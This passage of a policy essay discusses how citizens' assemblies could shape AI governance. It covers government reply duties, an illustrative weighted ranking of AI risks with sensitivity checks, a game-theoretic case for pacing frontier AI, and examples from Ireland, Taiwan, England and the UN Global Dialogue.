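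Under a duty to reply, the Commission would have to answer all 23 recommendations by a fixed date, perhaps six months after the handover. For each one, it would say whether it accepted, amended or rejected the recommendation and why, and name the official responsible and the next step. If one recommendation asked for a new label on political adverts made with AI, an acceptable answer would be "We reject this because an existing law already requires the label, and we will publish figures on enforcement by June", because the members and journalists could check both statements. A reply that said only "We share citizens' concerns" would not meet the duty.

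Ireland tried something close to this when it set up a Constitutional Convention in 2012. The government promised to answer each recommendation within four months and, if it accepted a change to the constitution, to say when it would hold a referendum. It missed some of these deadlines, but the public could see that it had. One of the recommendations it accepted led to the 2015 referendum that legalised same-sex marriage.

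A list of recommendations doesn't set priorities. An agency that can afford only five of 23 measures needs to know which ones participants would give up, and it will learn that only by asking them to rank the measures or divide a budget.

### Opening up a choice

In Andy Stirling's terms, a process "closes down" a choice when it produces a single recommendation for officials to cite as the answer, and "opens up" the choice when it shows how the best option depends on people's assumptions and values. If a panel reports only that "the public wants X", a minister can cite that instead of defending the decision herself. If it reports that X is best for people who care most about jobs and Y for those who care most about preventing deaths, the minister has to say which she cares about more and defend that choice.

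### A worked ranking

The following example shows how a panel could open up a ranking of AI risks. All its figures are illustrative.

A safety institute asks experts to estimate three risks. Chatbots give bad medical advice, which does some harm every year. A benefits system could fail and wrongly cut off thousands of families. Someone could start a pandemic with AI's help. The experts convert all harm to points so that they can compare a death with a lost income. That conversion involves value judgments, so the panel should be able to question it.

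| Risk | Yearly probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice from chatbots | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefits failure | 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 800 |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 |

Ranked by expected harm alone, chatbots come first and the pandemic last. The panel then gives an extra weight of 2 to irreversible harm, 1 to harm to people who did not consent to the risk, and 0.5 to harm to livelihoods. Wholly irreversible harm therefore counts three times as much as the same harm with none of these features. The experts and the panel together estimate what share of each risk's harm has each feature.

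| Risk | Irreversible | Without consent | To livelihoods | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice from chatbots | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Benefits failure | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2,160 |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,925 |

The score is the expected harm multiplied by 1 plus the weighted shares. For the benefits failure:

800 × (1 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 800 × 2.7 = 2,160

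The weights move the benefits failure to first place and chatbots to last. The panel should set its weights before it sees the scores, because members who have seen them may adjust the weights to get the ranking they want. If members revise the weights afterwards, the report should give both sets.

A sensitivity check then changes one figure at a time to see whether the ranking survives.

| Change | Chatbots | Benefits | Pandemic | First |
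|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 2,160 | 1,925 | Benefits |
| Weight on irreversibility 1 instead of 2 | 1,200 | 2,080 | 1,475 | Benefits |
| Weight on irreversibility 3 instead of 2 | 1,600 | 2,240 | 2,375 | Pandemic |
| No weight on livelihoods | 1,400 | 1,760 | 1,900 | Pandemic |
| Pandemic probability 1 in 10,000 | 1,400 | 2,160 | 193 | Benefits |
| Pandemic probability 1 in 100 | 1,400 | 2,160 | 19,250 | Pandemic |

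The benefits failure ranks above chatbots in every row, so the institute can rely on that ordering unless it rejects the panel's values altogether. The pandemic's rank is much less certain because its score depends far more on its probability than on the panel's decisions, and experts may well disagree about that probability by a factor of ten.

Panel members may also question the shares. The table assumes that chatbot users consented to the risk, but someone who clicked "accept" without knowing that the advice might be wrong has hardly consented. If the panel raised the share who did not consent from 0 to 0.5, the chatbot score would rise to 1,900, almost as high as the pandemic's.

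Suppose that 23 of the 40 members put the benefits failure first and 14 put the pandemic first, because they gave irreversible harm a weight of 3 or more. The other three refused to set weights, since they think nobody has the right to impose a risk of mass death on others for any benefit. A report that presented a single answer would give the benefits system as the public's top priority. A better one would print all three positions with the numbers behind them and let the 14 and the three explain their views in their own words. The three need the most space, because they object to the whole method of adding up harms, and no choice of weights can express that objection.

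The institute also needs to know how much its spending would reduce each risk before it spends its budget in that order. If £10 million would cut the benefits risk by 10% or the pandemic risk by 20%, it would remove 216 points of weighted harm if spent on the first and 385 if spent on the second. The institute should then spend the money on preventing pandemics, although the panel ranked them lower.

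### Who should set the pace of frontier AI?

The most ambitious current proposal concerns how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said the industry should pace itself and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

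In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, explain why agreement among chief executives isn't enough. American companies fear each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after the hare only if he expects someone else to do so first.

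Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other country does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, which is better than racing if *p* is above 40%. Neither country then needs a world government to force it to slow down, only enough evidence that the other is keeping its word.

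Landemore and Tang say that reassuring a rival takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can't provide that reassurance when AI companies bring them in and they apply the companies' own definitions of danger. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

The argument depends on how much a country gains by racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down. If that is worth 12, each country does better by racing whatever the other does: it gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival slows down, and 4 instead of nothing if the rival races. Proof that the rival has slowed down would then make racing more tempting. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the race could ruin everyone, including the leader. Donald Trump appears to disagree. His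 administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, and he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In the five polls Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could add public reasons to that pressure, but it couldn't change a president's estimate of what winning is worth unless he paid attention to it.

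The assembly also couldn't inspect a data centre itself, but its members could decide how much evidence of safety to require and who should look for it. That would at least take both decisions away from the companies.

They would also have to decide what to slow down. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), part of a public archive of speeches, covers an interview Tang gave two days before the essay appeared. Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, and said that uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating. Computing power that would go into poorly understood systems should go to these safe uses instead. An assembly asked only whether AI should slow down could not give this answer, so the organisers would have to let members treat different kinds of system differently.

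### One decision for many countries

A world assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot to match the world's population, would have about four Americans, 17 Chinese and 18 Indians. That is fair to individuals, but the American government is unlikely to accept a limit on American companies from an assembly with only four American members. Extra seats for countries with AI industries would give the most influence to the people who stand to gain most. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to say what they think.

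Separate national assemblies could reduce the difficulty by using the same questions and briefing. If members in several countries accepted the same limit, provided the other countries observed it too, each government could adopt it with some mandate from its own population.

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a staged version of this idea in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of users and draft a statement of what people want AI to do and never do. Participants would then deliberate with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that the United Nations could convene. She says the result would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and use over decades, though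 countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. This would influence governments, but too slowly for a decision about next year's models.

Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign with a more modest aim, which is to attach public deliberation to a meeting that already exists. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The campaign had sent its recommendations in May. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked the UN to:

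- identify questions that need wider public discussion and invite assemblies around the world to report on them to the 2027 meeting;
- create "docking points", such as a chance to influence the agenda beforehand and a place on the main programme;
- include affected communities in checking whether governments keep their commitments;
- track how public contributions shaped the discussion and tell the participants.

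Two of these requests match conditions for a sponsor, since tracking contributions is a form of later checking and docking points give an assembly somewhere to present its conclusions. As a precedent, Davies describes a global assembly linked to the 2025 climate summit in Brazil, in which 100 people spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. But the UN dialogue exists to exchange practices and encourage common approaches. If it takes no binding decisions, nobody there would have to act on an assembly's conclusions. Even organised groups had limited opportunities to engage governments directly this year, five coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They added that the meeting had not sufficiently represented women and Indigenous peoples.

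Davies' best evidence that deliberation affects policy comes from a single government department. In 2025 England's education department commissioned discussions about generative AI in schools. Teachers ran them from a toolkit, and more than 1,000 students took part in six weeks. The students stressed that AI should not weaken their relationships with teachers, and the department changed its standards for AI in schools, according to Davies, whose organisation helped with the project. The department wrote the standards itself, so it could act on the results without anyone else's agreement.

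### Secret information and speed

A panel on AI risk may need facts that a company has good reason to keep secret, such as how a model could help someone make a weapon. If members see the details, more people can leak them, and members can't explain their reasoning in public. Without the details, members have to rely on the company's account, which could be self-serving.

The panel could instead write the questions and let evaluators with full access answer them. It might ask whether the company tested if its model would help someone with biological weapons, whether the safeguards held, and what the evaluators couldn't check. The evaluators would publicly answer "yes", "no" or "couldn't verify", and the panel would decide in advance what follows from each. "Couldn't verify" should delay a release, because otherwise a company would gain by being hard to inspect. A regulator should appoint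 the evaluators and could pay them from a levy on the industry.

An assembly may need a year, and a company may release several models in that time. Xiyue's division of work helps with this problem. For example, a panel might decide in January that any model above a certain level of danger must wait 60 days for an outside check. Officials would apply the rule as models appeared, without calling the panel back. The panel would review their decisions the next January, and officials would have to explain any exceptions they had made.

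Taiwan's experience suggests that AI can also speed up deliberation itself. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do about scam adverts, many of which used deepfakes of famous people. It then chose 447 people to mirror the population and divided them into tables of ten. Participants could send an idea forward only by convincing the nine others at their table, as Tang describes in a talk on SayIt. In a 2025 account (SayIt), Tang says language models were used to process the transcripts of 45 rooms at once and find packages of measures that would please everyone slightly and make nobody very unhappy. The organisers read these back to the participants and experts. Tang says this processing used to take students days.

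One such package would have required digital signatures on adverts and made platforms liable for losses from unsigned ones. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers. Legislation followed faster than it did after any of the British exercises on GM crops or nanotechnology, though a government facing a wave of fraud might have passed similar rules anyway. The search for agreement leaves out proposals that divide people, as does the method behind Anthropic's public constitution, so organisers should publish the rejected proposals too.

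### When the sponsor is an AI company

Companies have the money and the users to run large public deliberations, and they have the most to gain from a favourable result. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, companies have so far set the agenda and often left out key questions, haven't had to follow the result, and have sometimes excluded people who know little about AI. OpenAI paid outside teams to design ways of consulting the public, but *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* compares the programme to market research because it had no connection to the company's decisions on releases. Landemore, who advised the programme, is also disappointed by what came of it but wants OpenAI to finish the work on a much larger scale.

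Her plan would make this dependence worse at first, since the companies' own chatbots would question people and summarise the answers. She acknowledges that the models tend to compress the world's moral differences, according to research she cites, and that a few companies would still control them even if several models checked each other. She thinks the later stages, in which people talk to each other, would correct the early draft. But if governments never paid for those stages, the world would be left with the companies' version. It would be safer to secure public money for the assemblies before starting the consultation, and to let an independent group check the summary against a sample of the original answers.

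A company could also pay into a fund it doesn't control, as it might pay a regulator's fee, and have no say over who organises the panel or what it asks. The organiser would still have to publish its contract, and the panel would need a reply from someone with the power to change the company's plans.

In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell asks why the debate centres on deliberation and selection by lot, when democratic politics also involves conflict between organised groups. He says many supporters of panels sincerely believe in their approach. His point matters for the design of panels because members chosen by lot have no organisation behind them if a minister ignores their report. A union, patients' group or campaign that followed the work from the start could insist on a reply.
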